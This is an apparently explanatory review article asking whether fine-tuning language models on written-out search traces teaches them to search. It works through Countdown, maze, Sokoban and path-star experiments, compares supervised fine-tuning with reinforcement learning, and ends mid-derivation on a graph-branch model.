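# Does fine-tuning on reasoning traces teach language models to search?

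## What search is, and the three places a language model can do it

In artificial intelligence, search means trying possible steps towards a goal, dropping those that fail and continuing from another point. Chess engines and route planners work this way. A language model seems to work differently. It is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, predicting each token from the text before it. Yet language models often solve more puzzles when trained on search traces, which record a search in order, including its dead ends, than when trained on finished solutions, which give only the steps leading to the answer. Researchers disagree about why. The model may have learned to search, may be copying the form of a search, or may benefit just from writing more before it answers.

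### Countdown as a search problem

Much of the research uses Countdown, a number game named after a television quiz. The player gets a few numbers and a target, and must reach the target by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, using each number exactly once. For example, the numbers might be 2, 5, 9 and 11, and the target 48.

A state is the set of numbers still available. A step picks two of them, applies an operation and puts the result back. The step 9×5=45 leaves 2, 11 and 45. This state is a dead end, even though 45 is only three short of the target, 48. All 48 ways to finish from it miss the target, and the nearest whole number they produce is 54. A solver that has entered this state must backtrack, which means returning to an earlier state and trying another step. Back at the start, 5×11=55 leaves 2, 9 and 55. Then 55−9=46, and 46+2=48.

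The possible lines of play form a tree, whose branches are the steps open at each state. Four numbers make six pairs, and each pair allows four operations, so there are 24 opening steps. The second step starts with three numbers, which make three pairs, and the last step has only one pair. That makes (6×4)×(3×4)×(1×4) = 24×12×4 = 1,152 complete paths, the figure *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) gives for the four-number game. This total counts different orders of steps separately, even when they amount to the same solution. At least four of the paths reach 48 in the example, because a player can add the 2 before subtracting the 9, or work out 9−2=7 first.

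Adding a fifth number multiplies the count by 40, to 46,080, and written-out searches grow accordingly. *Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) trained a model on Countdown searches written as text. It kept to four numbers partly because a search with five can run to 60,000 tokens.

Search algorithms differ mainly in the order in which they visit states. Depth-first search follows one branch to its end before trying the next, which takes little memory but can waste a lot of time. For example, if it starts with 9×5, it may work through all 48 endings below that step before it returns to the start.

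Breadth-first search examines every state one step from the start, then every state two steps away, and so on. In the example, it examines 24 states and then 288 before it completes a single path. It finds the solution with the fewest steps but has to examine many states, so practical versions keep only the best few at each level.

A* search always expands the state with the lowest value of f = g + h, where g is the cost of the path so far and h is a heuristic, an estimate of the remaining cost. If h never overestimates, A* finds the lowest-cost solution (Wei, Zhang and colleagues' 2026 survey, *When LLM Meets Tree Search*). That guarantee is useful in mazes, where routes differ in length, but of little use in four-number Countdown problems, where every solution takes three steps.

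A heuristic can favor the wrong step. One that Gandhi and colleagues used measures the distance between the target and the sum of the available numbers. With a target of 48, the sum after 9×5 is 58, which is 10 away, and the sum after 5×11 is 66, which is 18 away. The heuristic therefore ranks 9×5, a dead end, above 5×11, which leads to a solution, so a solver guided by it still has to be able to backtrack.

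### Training and scoring

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training of a model to predict the next token of example texts. For a problem x and an example text y₁, y₂, … it minimises the loss −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁), which is small when the model gives high probability to each token that comes next. The formula is the same whether the example is a finished solution or a search trace. For the puzzle above, a finished solution has three lines of arithmetic, while a search trace also contains 9×5=45, the failures below it and the return. Many of the controlled Countdown experiments apply this loss to small models that start from random weights, which is strictly training from scratch rather than fine-tuning. Applying their results to large pretrained models therefore requires some caution.

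During this training, the model always continues from the example's text rather than its own, an arrangement called teacher forcing. Even if the model would have written 9×5=54, it continues from the example's correct 45. When it later solves a problem alone, it has to continue from its own 54, which it never did in training.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses no example text. The model writes its own attempts, a program checks the answers, and training makes the accepted attempts more likely. For Countdown, the program only has to check that the arithmetic is right, that each number is used once, and that the result equals the target. The reward doesn't depend on whether the text before the answer is orderly, so the model need not follow the order of any solver and can also write useless steps.

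Pass@k is the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves, so pass@1 is the success rate with a single attempt. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k succeeds is 1−(1−p)ᵏ. A model that is right one time in ten therefore solves the problem within ten attempts about 65 per cent of the time. Best-of-n uses a model in a similar way, drawing n independent attempts and counting a success if a checker accepts any of them.

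A language model can be much more likely to solve a problem in many attempts than in one. Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on worked solutions to mathematics problems. Its single most likely answer was right about 40 per cent of the time, and at least one of 64 sampled answers was right close to 85 per cent of the time. Benefiting from the extra attempts requires a reliable checker to identify a correct answer. They also use the term "best-of-N" when a trained scoring model, which can make mistakes, picks one attempt.

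### External, written and internal search

In external search, a program calls the model many times and decides which partial solutions to continue. Tree of Thoughts is the best-known method of this kind. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) describes another, for chess and other games. The model proposes moves and estimates their value, while a program keeps the tree and runs Monte Carlo tree search, which spends more trials on branches where earlier trials went well. Because the program does the backtracking, the system could recover from a mistake even if the model could not.

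In written search, the model searches in the text it generates, with no outside program steering it. It backtracks by writing a line that returns to an earlier state. Dead ends stay in the text, so later tokens can draw on them, but the model can also lose track of them. Schultz and colleagues also trained a model to search this way, writing out a small tree of moves and replies before naming its choice.

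Internal search would take place in the network's activations, the numbers it computes between reading the text and producing a token. Each run from input to next token, called a forward pass, goes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations the model can do in sequence before it writes something. On the example puzzle, a model searching internally would compare 9×5 with 5×11, reject 9×5 and write 5×11=55 straight away. A model that had memorised a similar puzzle, or guessed well, would write the same line, so the text alone can't tell us whether the model searched.

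The literature has no settled names for these three. Schultz and colleagues call written search "internal search", and Gandhi and colleagues likewise describe their written traces as "internally-structured". Kim, Doo and Seo (2026), in *TSLM*, say that their model internalises a search tree, but the search is partly written and partly external, because a program reads the markers that the model writes after each candidate step, splits the branches into separate texts and sends each one back to the model. Wei and colleagues use "internalizing" for distillation, in which developers run an external search, keep its good results and train a model on them. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* uses the same verb both for models that write out an A* search of a maze and for models that solve small mazes without writing any search.

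Other authors do use "implicit" to mean unwritten. Qin and colleagues use it for reasoning that the model does not verbalise, and the survey *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) defines implicit reasoning as multi-step reasoning without emitted traces. The "implicit search" in *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2025) fits none of the three places well. Their chess model starts from noise and refines its next move together with a prediction of the following moves and board positions, over 20 rounds by default. It uses no tree-search program, but it outputs the predicted boards and takes many passes through the network.

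Some findings seem to conflict only because they concern search in different places. Schultz and colleagues report that internal search, which the model writes out as text, improves play as its budget grows. Qin and colleagues conclude that detailed search traces can discourage implicit reasoning, which happens without text. A model could easily show both effects.

### What would count as evidence

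Good answers alone do not show whether a model searched or copied, so distinguishing the two requires tests on which a searching model and a copying one would behave differently. Four such tests are in use, and none is decisive by itself.

**Harder problems than those in training.** The rules for trying, rejecting and returning are the same in larger puzzles, so a model that has learned them should keep much of its success there. A model that copies only the form should do well near its training examples, get worse quickly beyond them, and solve few problems that defeated the solver whose traces it learned from. Kim and colleagues trained models on 10×10 grid mazes and tested them on 20×20 ones. Models trained on the full search as one running text scored 99.7 per cent on the small grids and 81.1 per cent on the large ones, while those trained on finished solutions scored 78.2 and 33.0 per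 cent. That favours the traces, but a habit of marking blocked squares would also carry over to a bigger grid, and it involves little search. A model that fails on larger problems may still be following a sound procedure, because they need longer traces, and it may run out of room or lose its place.

**Valid steps on which the answer depends.** A trace is valid if every step is a legal step of the algorithm it imitates, applied to the given problem. In Countdown, a program can check this line by line. If a model has only learned to copy the form of a search, its traces should look like searches but contain faults, such as using a number twice, returning to a state that never occurred, or abandoning a branch just before it would have succeeded. Gandhi and colleagues found few such faults in their model's traces, with errors in 0.8 per cent of state explorations and about two arithmetic errors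 per trace.

Checking that the steps are valid is only half of the test, because a model can write correct steps and get its answer another way. To check whether the answer depends on the steps, an experimenter changes one and lets the model continue. Suppose 55−9=46 becomes 55−9=44. If the answer depends on the written steps, the model should either use 44 in the next line or go back and correct the error. If it still answers 48 without correcting the error, the written steps did not produce the answer.

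**Success with fewer written steps.** If a model does part of the search in its activations, it should be able to leave out some written steps and still solve the problem. Qin and colleagues removed one step of look-ahead from the traces before training, and accuracy rose. A model that only copies the form of the traces should do worse with steps removed, because it has only the familiar sequence of lines to rely on. Accuracy should also fall if the gain comes from writing more. But a model that really searches in writing would also do worse without steps it needed, so failure is evidence against internal search and tells us little about written search. Success doesn't prove much either when the omitted step is small. The last move in Countdown involves one pair of numbers and four operations, and a network might settle it by recognising the pair.

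**Representations of future states that change the choice.** This test looks for future states in the network's activations and asks whether they affect what the model chooses. While a model is writing 5×11, its activations might already encode the 46 that comes on the next line, and researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect it. But a successful probe is not enough to show planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, though the model isn't planning. This objection applies strongly to search traces, because a model that copies a depth-first solver writes lines in a highly regular order. A probe may well be able to predict its future text from that regularity alone.

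Hanna and Ameisen therefore require that the representation both cause the model to produce the future word and shape the preceding text so that the word fits. In their example, a model completes a sentence about someone who handles financial records. Features representing "accountant" are active before the article, and suppressing them makes the model less likely to write "an". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) likewise alters internal features and examines the effect on both the later word and the words leading up to it, to distinguish planning from improvisation.

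If a model has only copied the form of search, probes may succeed while such interventions leave its choice of step unchanged. This has happened outside search tasks. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) studied rhyming couplets and found that most of the models it tested, including Llama 3 models of up to 70 billion parameters, held information suited to planning the rhyme at the line break but did not use it. Even a positive result would not establish search. A representation of one future word that has a causal effect is evidence of a plan, but search also requires the network to hold alternatives and reject some of them. On the Countdown puzzle, evidence of this would be that the network represents both 9×5 and its failure, and that the model chooses 9×5 when the representation of failure is removed.

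## Training on written-out searches compared with training on finished solutions

To turn a search into training text, a program runs a solver and writes a line for each thing the solver does. The finished solution to the earlier puzzle, with the numbers 2, 5, 9 and 11 and the target 48, needs only four lines:

```
State [2, 5, 9, 11], target 48
5×11=55, leaving [2, 9, 55]
55−9=46, leaving [2, 46]
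46+2=48, goal reached
```

A search trace of the same puzzle could start with the dead end 9×5=45:

```
State [2, 5, 9, 11], target 48
Try 9×5=45, making node 1 [2, 11, 45]
Go to node 1
State [2, 11, 45], target 48
Try 11−2=9, making node 1.1 [9, 45]
Go to node 1.1
State [9, 45], target 48
Try 45+9=54; 54 is not 48, no solution
Try 45−9=36; 36 is not 48, no solution
Go to node 1
State [2, 11, 45], target 48
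Try 45+2=47, making node 1.2 [11, 47]
Go to node 1.2
State [11, 47], target 48
Try 47+11=58; 58 is not 48, no solution
Try 47−11=36; 36 is not 48, no solution
Go to start
State [2, 5, 9, 11], target 48
Try 5×11=55, making node 2 [2, 9, 55]
Go to node 2
State [2, 9, 55], target 48
Try 55−9=46, making node 2.1 [2, 46]
Go to node 2.1
State [2, 46], target 48
Try 46+2=48; 48 is 48, goal reached
```

This simplifies the layout that Gandhi and colleagues used in Stream of Search. A real solver would usually try more steps below 45 before leaving it. When the search backtracks, the trace lists the earlier node and repeats the numbers available there, so the model doesn't have to infer from the preceding text which numbers are available again.

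Gandhi and colleagues write out the current state, the target, the choice of node to explore, the backtracking and the goal checks. They leave out the heuristic values and the pruning, which is the solver's decision to ignore some branches. The trace above gives no reason for trying 9×5 before 5×11, although a solver guided by the sum of the numbers would prefer it. The step 9×11=99 never appears because it leaves 2, 5 and 99, whose sum is 58 away from the target of 48, and the depth-first solver skips any state whose distance is greater than the target. A model trained on such traces has to learn the solver's preferences from the steps shown and their order. Gandhi and colleagues left out the heuristic values and pruning deliberately, because they expected the model to form its own internal versions of these operations, which later training could then improve.

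### The gain from search traces

Gandhi and colleagues trained two 250-million-parameter models from random weights on the same 500,000 four-number puzzles, one on finished solutions and the other on search traces. The traces came from 12 solvers. Two used depth-first search, each with a different heuristic, and ten used breadth-first search with the same two heuristics and a limit of one to five branches. Besides the sum heuristic from the earlier example, they used the distance between the sum and the nearest factor of the target, which favours states from which a multiplication might finish the puzzle. (Searchformer, a model from the same period, learned from A* traces only.)

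The solvers had to run short, less thorough searches because the model could handle only 4,096 tokens at a time. Only 285,501 of the traces, about 57 per cent, reached the target. The model was also trained on the traces that failed.

On new sets of numbers, the model trained on searches solved 51.27 per cent of the puzzles and the model trained on finished solutions solved 25.73 per cent. When the targets were also new, the search-trained model solved 49 per cent. It did slightly worse than the average of its 12 solvers, but the solvers had exact arithmetic and a program to keep track of the states, while the model had to write out both the arithmetic and the states as text.

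The finished solutions contained a fault that may have lowered the baseline's score. Moon, Park and Song (2024), in *Guided Stream of Search*, found that when a puzzle contained the same number twice and a step used one copy, the original code removed both. In their example, 28×23=644 should leave another 28 available, but the text omits it and then uses it two steps later. Some of the baseline's training examples therefore broke the rules. The effect was probably small, since Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Step Back to Leap Forward*, wrote finished solutions with their own solver, fine-tuned a pretrained Llama model with 1 billion parameters on them, and got 28.60 per cent.

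The search-trained model's traces contain few errors, and most of those are arithmetic mistakes. The model jumps to a node that the trace never created only about once in 125 traces, so it kept track of the search tree much more reliably than it did arithmetic.

They also measured how much the states the model visited overlapped with those each solver visited on the same puzzle, dividing the number of shared states by the number in the longer trace. The overlap was highest (0.57) with depth-first search guided by the sum and lowest (0.27) with a breadth-first solver that kept five branches, so the model was clearly not copying any single solver. But it had learned from 12 solvers, and a model that imitated a different one on each puzzle would also overlap only moderately with each. These figures therefore don't show whether the model had learned a general way of searching or a blend of the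 solvers' methods.

*On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model on Countdown traces from a modified A* solver, with a heuristic designed to resemble human play. The researchers say they do not assume the trained model runs A* internally or stores alternative states, since it learned only to predict the next token of the traces.

### Going beyond the solvers

A model that only imitates the solvers it learned from should fail on the puzzles they fail on. Gandhi and colleagues tested whether their model could do better by learning from its own successful searches. Using STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), they had the model write searches for the training puzzles, kept 100,000 that reached the target, and fine-tuned the original search-trained model on them. Three rounds raised its accuracy from 51.27 to 55.59 per cent. APA, a reinforcement learning method that rewarded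 correct and short traces, brought accuracy to 56.52 per cent.

Both methods also shortened successful searches, from an average of 75 states visited to about 65. APA cut arithmetic errors from 2.25 to 0.67 per trace. STaR tripled the number of jumps to nonexistent nodes, though these remained rare. Both improved models visited more of the states that the factor heuristic ranks highly, and the APA model overlapped less with the solvers.

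For each training puzzle, the dataset holds an attempt by one of 12 solvers. The improved models solved about 36 per cent of 10,000 training puzzles on which that attempt had failed, but some of the other 11 solvers might have succeeded on them. The models solved about 4 per cent of 10,000 harder puzzles on which all 12 solvers had failed. The solvers miss solutions because they prune branches, so a model that occasionally departs from their choices would find some of those solutions by luck. The 4 per cent result shows that the models can depart from the solvers' choices, but it is weak evidence of a new strategy.

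A model that learns only from its own successful searches gets no examples from the puzzles it cannot solve. Moon and colleagues addressed this by using the known solutions to the training puzzles. A search-trained model completed 73 per cent of the puzzles when given the first step of a solution as a hint, and 92 per cent when given the first two. But the model would have been unlikely to write the resulting texts on its own, and the researchers feared that training on them would disturb what it had already learned.

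Instead, they put the hint inside a failed search. Suppose the model has tried 9×5 and then 2×11 on the example puzzle, without success. A program picks one of these opening steps at random, say 2×11, and replaces it with 5×11=55. It deletes everything after the line where the search enters that node, and the model continues from there. If the model still misses 55−9=46, the program inserts that step in the same way. The result reads like a search that failed at first and then found the right step.

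Moon and colleagues repaired the dataset and switched to a different 250-million-parameter design, which alone raised accuracy on familiar targets to 57.5 per cent. Adding reinforcement learning raised it to 65.1 per cent, or to 74.8 per cent when training on guided searches came first. Ordinary self-training before reinforcement learning made almost no difference to the final accuracy.

They later repeated the work with Llama-3.2-1B and reported success rates for up to 32 attempts. Moon, Park and Song, in *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training*, give these percentages for familiar targets:

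| Training | 1 attempt | 8 attempts | 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver traces | 55.3 | 73.3 | 77.1 |
| Then the model's own successful searches | 62.3 | 73.6 | 76.6 |
| Then guided searches | 62.7 | 90.8 | 96.8 |

Guidance added almost nothing to ordinary self-training when the model had one attempt at each puzzle, but it added 20 points when the model had 32. Ordinary self-training made the model more reliable on puzzles it could already solve sometimes, but the share it could solve at all stayed at about 77 per cent. With guided searches, the model could solve nearly every puzzle at least occasionally, although making use of this takes many attempts and a checker to identify the correct solution.

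The effect was much weaker outside Countdown. Moon and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B to repair its own programs, where each step of the search is a complete candidate program. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, guidance raised the success rate from 9.4 to 10.5 per cent with one attempt and from 30.4 to 33.9 per cent with 32 attempts.

### Making the tree explicit

The traces in Stream of Search have numbered nodes, so a reader can always tell where the search resumes. Ordinary reasoning text rarely shows this. A model may write that it will try another approach without identifying the point it is going back to. Kang, Teh and Lee (2026), in *LinTree*, tested how much the numbering matters.

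The experiments used Qwen3-0.6B, a pretrained model with 600 million parameters, and three puzzles. In Blocks World the player rearranges stacks of blocks, in Navigation the player crosses a grid with obstacles, and in Sokoban the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Each puzzle had 20,000 searches, written in two formats. In the plain format, each line gives an action and the state it produces. The other format records the same searches but adds a parent pointer to each line, which is the number of the state the action starts from.

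After fine-tuning on the traces, they applied reinforcement learning with a reward for valid searches that ended in a correct plan, reduced slightly for longer searches. To succeed, a model had to find the goal and then copy out the sequence of actions leading to it. Kang and colleagues also report how often a failed run had found the goal but written the wrong plan. From this one can work out how often the search itself succeeded (all figures in per cent):

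| Puzzle | Parent pointers | Search found the goal, after SFT | Correct plan, after SFT | Correct plan, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks World | No | 94.1 | 90.0 | 97.3 |
| Blocks World | Yes | 92.3 | 89.6 | 100.0 |
| Navigation | No | 99.7 | 90.6 | 94.9 |
| Navigation | Yes | 99.7 | 95.2 | 100.0 |
| Sokoban | No | 95.2 | 74.8 | 85.9 |
| Sokoban | Yes | 93.4 | 85.6 | 89.6 |

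After supervised fine-tuning, the pointers helped the models extract the solution from their own searches, but did not help them find the goal. In Sokoban, a model without pointers found the goal in about 95 per cent of the puzzles but wrote a correct plan for only 75 per cent. The comparison slightly favours the plain format, because Kang and colleagues counted the goal as found whenever the visited states could be joined into a route. Even so, most of the difference comes from copying the solution out of the search. After reinforcement learning, the pointers also made the search more efficient, with 53 states expanded per Sokoban puzzle instead of 64.

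Kang and colleagues compared these written searches with an external one, in which the same language model, with an added scoring layer, rated one possible move at a time. After reinforcement learning, the external search solved at least 99 per cent of the problems in each of the three puzzles. Written search without pointers solved fewer in all three, even though the model could see everything it had tried. With pointers, it matched the external search in Blocks World and Navigation and needed fewer expansions. In Sokoban, it matched the external search only when a program stopped it from writing illegal moves, which the external search could not make.

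In Kang and colleagues' experiments, models trained on either format failed to learn a valid search when the Navigation traces silently skipped moves into walls. Training worked once the traces included a line for each blocked move. Kang and colleagues suggest that the heuristic makes one direction look best, so a trace that takes another direction without explanation seems to contradict it. Gandhi and colleagues' model learned from Countdown traces that omitted pruned branches, so what a trace can safely omit seems to depend on the puzzle.

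Every model that wrote out searches in *LinTree* had learned from search traces. The experiment therefore shows how the form of a trace affects results, but not how well training on finished plans would have worked.

### When a program carries out the backtracking

Yang and colleagues, and Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026) in *Search, Fail, Recover*, trained models to write a short marker when a line of work has gone wrong. A program then returns to an earlier step. Both methods fall between search that the model writes out and search that an external program runs.

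Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on 500,000 Countdown examples. Half were finished solutions, and the other half each contained the beginning of a solution, a wrong step and the marker. Training skipped the wrong step so that the model would learn to react to mistakes without learning to make them. Only a fifth of the wrong steps were legal moves that departed from the solution, like 9×5 in the example. The rest were arithmetic errors or used unavailable numbers. Most of the examples with wrong steps therefore taught the model to notice broken rules, which is easier than recognising a dead end.

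At inference, a program samples N continuations from the model and sets aside those with the marker. It can then take some of these back one step and have the model try again. Finally, it picks the candidate to which the model gives the highest average probability. The 1-billion-parameter model's results on familiar targets show where the gain comes from:

| Training and procedure | Solved (per cent) |
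|---|---|
| Finished solutions, single most likely continuation | 28.60 |
| Backtracking examples, single most likely continuation | 28.92 |
| Backtracking examples, 32 samples, no return | 70.66 |
| Backtracking examples, 32 samples, one return | 73.54 |

Training alone produced almost no improvement, and in the 3-billion-parameter model it lowered the success rate of the most likely continuation from 33.98 to 27.56 per cent. Almost all of the 45-point gain appeared once the program drew many samples and discarded those that the model had marked as faulty. Returning to an earlier step added only about three points, and allowing more returns added little. Yang and colleagues interpret the marker as a built-in evaluator of the current state. Their results support that interpretation better than the claim in their abstract that the model has internalised search.

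They also fine-tuned a model on finished solutions and used a separately trained scoring model to choose among its samples. This method reached 41.26 per cent with eight samples but fell to 25.60 per cent with 32, probably because a larger sample contains more wrong answers that happen to score well. The marker was evidently a better filter than that scoring model. A more direct comparison would have used the same sampling and selection by probability for the model trained on finished solutions.

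Yang and colleagues then collected the correct solutions that this procedure found, fine-tuned the model on them and repeated the process three times. The model's single most likely continuation improved by about 40 points in the first round and eventually did better than the sampling procedure. The improved model solved most puzzles without writing a search. This counts against the view that finished solutions make poor training text, since the model was again trained on finished solutions, though now on ones it had found itself. Part of the gain may come from the extra rounds of training.

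Beresnev and colleagues took their failures from the model's own attempts. They first fine-tuned Qwen3 models on correct chains of steps. The model then tried to continue from points along those chains, beginning near the end and working back to the start, while a checker tested each step. When a branch failed, it became an example in which the right response was to backtrack to a particular step and give a reason. At inference, a program deletes the text after that step and inserts a short note on what went wrong. The baseline was a model fine-tuned only on the correct chains:

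| Task | Model | Correct chains only (per cent) | With failed branches (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden graph | Qwen3-0.6B | 3.8 | 76.5 |
| 4×4 Sudoku, mixed difficulty | Qwen3-4B | 65 | 82 |
| 4×4 Sudoku, hardest level | Qwen3-4B | 48 | 66 |
| The same with written reasons, mixed | Qwen3-4B | 31 | 58 |
| The same with written reasons, hardest | Qwen3-4B | 20 | 34 |
| Blocksworld | Qwen3-4B | 29.4 | 50.4 |

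(In their abstract, Beresnev and colleagues give the Blocksworld gain as 13 points, but their detailed results show 21.)

The hidden-graph puzzle gives the clearest evidence of useful backtracking. The model has to get from a start to a goal but is given only the exits from its current position, so it cannot identify dead ends in advance and must be able to go back. The model trained on searches that included failed branches backtracked about twice per puzzle, and 48 per cent of these moves returned to exactly the point where it had gone wrong.

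In Blocksworld, backtracking explains much less. The model trained with failed branches was the only one to solve about a quarter of the test tasks, and it backtracked in only about 11 per cent of those successes, or about 3 per cent of all tasks. Most of the improvement must have come from something else in the training, such as practice on the model's own partial solutions. Backtracking mattered more on longer tasks. When the reference plan had 28 actions, about half of the successes involved backtracking, though there were few successes at that length.

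In the Sudoku experiments, when Beresnev and colleagues trained models on the failed branches for three passes instead of one, the models chose better points to return to but usually solved fewer puzzles. Returning to a better point helps little if the model then continues badly from there.

A model could also learn to backtrack out of habit, regardless of need. The counts in *Teaching LLMs String Matching, Backtracking, and Error Recovery* (2026) are evidence against this for one model, fine-tuned on puzzles about rules for manipulating strings of bits. It never backtracked on the 148 simplest puzzles, but did so on 8 per cent of the middle group and 37 per cent of the most complex. These counts do not prove, as the paper claims, that the model did more than memorise successful paths. It could have learned that complex-looking puzzles tend to come with more backtracking, and the counts do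 not show how many of the recoveries led to a right answer.

### Text length, training data and pretraining

Search traces include dead ends and are also much longer than finished solutions. Gandhi and colleagues print one puzzle in both forms, and the finished solution takes nine lines while the search takes about 75. A model that writes more does more computation before it finishes. Their scoring also favours long traces, because a trace counts as correct if the solution appears anywhere in it. The search-trained model could therefore try dozens of states, while the other model had to get three steps right the first time. The search-trained model scored 51 per cent against the other's 26, but this cannot show that search works better for the same amount of computation, which is why Qin and colleagues compared the two with computation held equal.

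Length cannot be the whole explanation, though. On the hidden graph, the model trained with failed branches wrote 11 steps on average, while the baseline wrote 24. Failed runs tend to be long because they can continue for up to 30 steps, but the baseline's extra steps evidently did not help it. In Blocksworld, the two models wrote about the same number of steps. In *LinTree*, adding pointers to the same searches improved the plans in Navigation and Sokoban without adding any exploration.

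Fine-tuning can also make a model wordier without making it search more, so longer traces alone don't show that it has learned to search. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning increased a model's average answer length from 7,148 to 8,361 tokens, while the measured frequency of backtracking fell from 24.2 to 14.4. The authors think the model was imitating the wordiness of its examples.

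The search-trained model was trained on far more text than the model trained on finished solutions, so some of its advantage may come from practice in arithmetic and in keeping track of numbers. Both models trained for 50,000 steps with the same number of examples per step, but even a failed trace contains dozens of correct calculations and state updates, compared with three calculations in a finished solution. Gandhi and colleagues stress that the search-trained model did better with only 285,501 correct examples, compared with 500,000 for the other model, but that count excludes the correct calculations in failed traces.

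Beresnev and colleagues partly tested the effect of extra data by fine-tuning a fresh model once on everything collected during their repeated training. On mixed Sudoku, this model solved 69 or 74 per cent of puzzles, depending on how they had explored. Training on correct chains alone gave 65 per cent, and the best model from the repeated process reached 82 per cent. The collected data, including failures, therefore accounted for at most about half of the gain, and the rest depended on alternating between training and new attempts.

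Gandhi and colleagues' models started from random weights and had to learn arithmetic, the rules and the format from the same texts. A pretrained model already knows much of this, so it might gain less from seeing searches. Two results for Llama-3.2-1B suggest that a large gain remains. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned it on finished solutions, and it solved 28.60 per cent of four-number puzzles with familiar targets. When Moon and colleagues fine-tuned it on solver traces, it solved 55.3 per cent in one attempt. The two groups used different training sets and settings, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is about as wide as the one Gandhi and colleagues found in models trained from scratch.

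## Why copying finished solutions does not teach a model to turn back

Finished solutions omit wrong turns, so a model trained on them sees no examples of turning back. A model that always chose the right step wouldn't need to turn back, but finished solutions can also fail to teach it how to choose. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) showed this with a puzzle that is easy to solve from the correct end.

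### The path-star task

In a path-star graph, several arms leave one start node, and each arm is a single chain of nodes. The model gets the connections in random order, the start, and a goal at the end of one arm, and has to write the path from the start to the goal. Suppose the start is 7, the goal is 4, and there are two arms, 7→3→18→12 and 7→9→25→4. The answer is 7, 9, 25, 4. Working backwards from the goal is easy because the solver never has to choose between nodes. Only 25 leads to 4, only 9 leads to 25, and 9 is next to the start. The solver then reverses the order of these nodes to write the path.

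Teacher forcing gives the model an easier way to fit the training examples. When it learns to predict 25, the correct 9 is already in its input, so it can look up the connection that begins with 9 and copy the other end. The same lookup then gives 4. This makes every term in the training loss small except the one for the first node after the start, because two connections begin with 7 and the lookup can't determine which to follow. Bachmann and Nagarajan call the lookup the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's cues.

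The first node is then very hard to learn. To predict 9, the network has to chain l backward lookups without writing any of them down, and one wrong lookup makes the prediction no better than a guess. If each lookup has |C| candidate operations, there are |C|ˡ combinations. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that, under assumptions of this kind, learning from the first node alone takes time that grows exponentially with l.

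The researchers trained three models on 200,000 graphs until the models fitted the training data: a small transformer starting from random weights, a pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which has a different architecture. On new graphs of the same shape, accuracy was about 1/d, where d is the number of arms, the same as choosing an arm at random. When the researchers supplied a random first node, the models nearly always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

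Two changes to the training support this explanation. Models trained to write the path backward, from the goal to the start, did far better, and even those trained from random weights could solve the task. The other change replaced the correct preceding nodes with a filler token, which made the lookup impossible. Models trained this way succeeded on some of the easier graphs, but on most they couldn't fit even the training examples.

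A more familiar criticism of next-token prediction is that small errors accumulate. With an error rate of 1 per cent per token, about 87 per cent of 200-token answers contain a mistake. A program that checks the text and backtracks could repair such mistakes, but Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that no such program can help a model that never learned to plan. This claim seems too strong for their own puzzle, because the model reliably follows any arm. A program that compared the end of each arm with the goal, and ruled out arms already tried, would need to try (d+1)/2 of the d arms on average. A model could do the same in writing if it had learned to return to the start.

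*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) also found chance-level accuracy on path-star graphs of various sizes. The cause of this failure is less settled. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models*, re-examined the case against teacher forcing. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, notes that ordinary language models can represent a solution but leaves open whether teacher-forced training can find it.

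A model can learn to make the first choice under other conditions. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to predict only the next node on a path to a goal, so there were no later nodes to look up. A model trained on a carefully balanced mixture of graphs was nearly perfect, including on star-shaped ones. But its training took 883 million examples, over 4,000 times as many as Bachmann and Nagarajan used, and each position could attend to the whole input, which ordinary language models don't allow. Learning also became harder as the graphs grew.

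### The cost of a wrong branch

In *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, Wei and Kim (2026) assume that the model cannot tell which branch is right, and ask how long the model takes to recover from a wrong one. In their graph, W branches leave a fork. Each branch has K stages, each a pair of nodes joined by L parallel edges. Single edges link the fork to the first stage, each stage to the next, and the last stage to a leaf. One of the W leaves is the target.

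The model is a table that gives the probability of each possible next edge, based on which edge the model just crossed and in which direction. It has no other memory, so its choice can't depend on which branches it visited earlier or which leaf is the target. Before fine-tuning, all edges at a node are equally likely, including the one the model just crossed.

SFT uses shortest paths from the source to the leaves, with the usual next-step loss. For a state s (an edge and a direction) and a next move a, the gradient of the loss L with respect to the table entry Θ is

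∂L/∂Θ(s,a) = d(s) × (π(a|s) − p(a|s))

Here d(s) is how often the state s occurs in the examples, π is the model's probability of making the move, and p is how often the examples make it. A shortest path only moves outward, so d(s) is zero for every state in which the model is heading back to the fork. Training therefore never changes the entries for those states, while it makes the outward moves almost certain.

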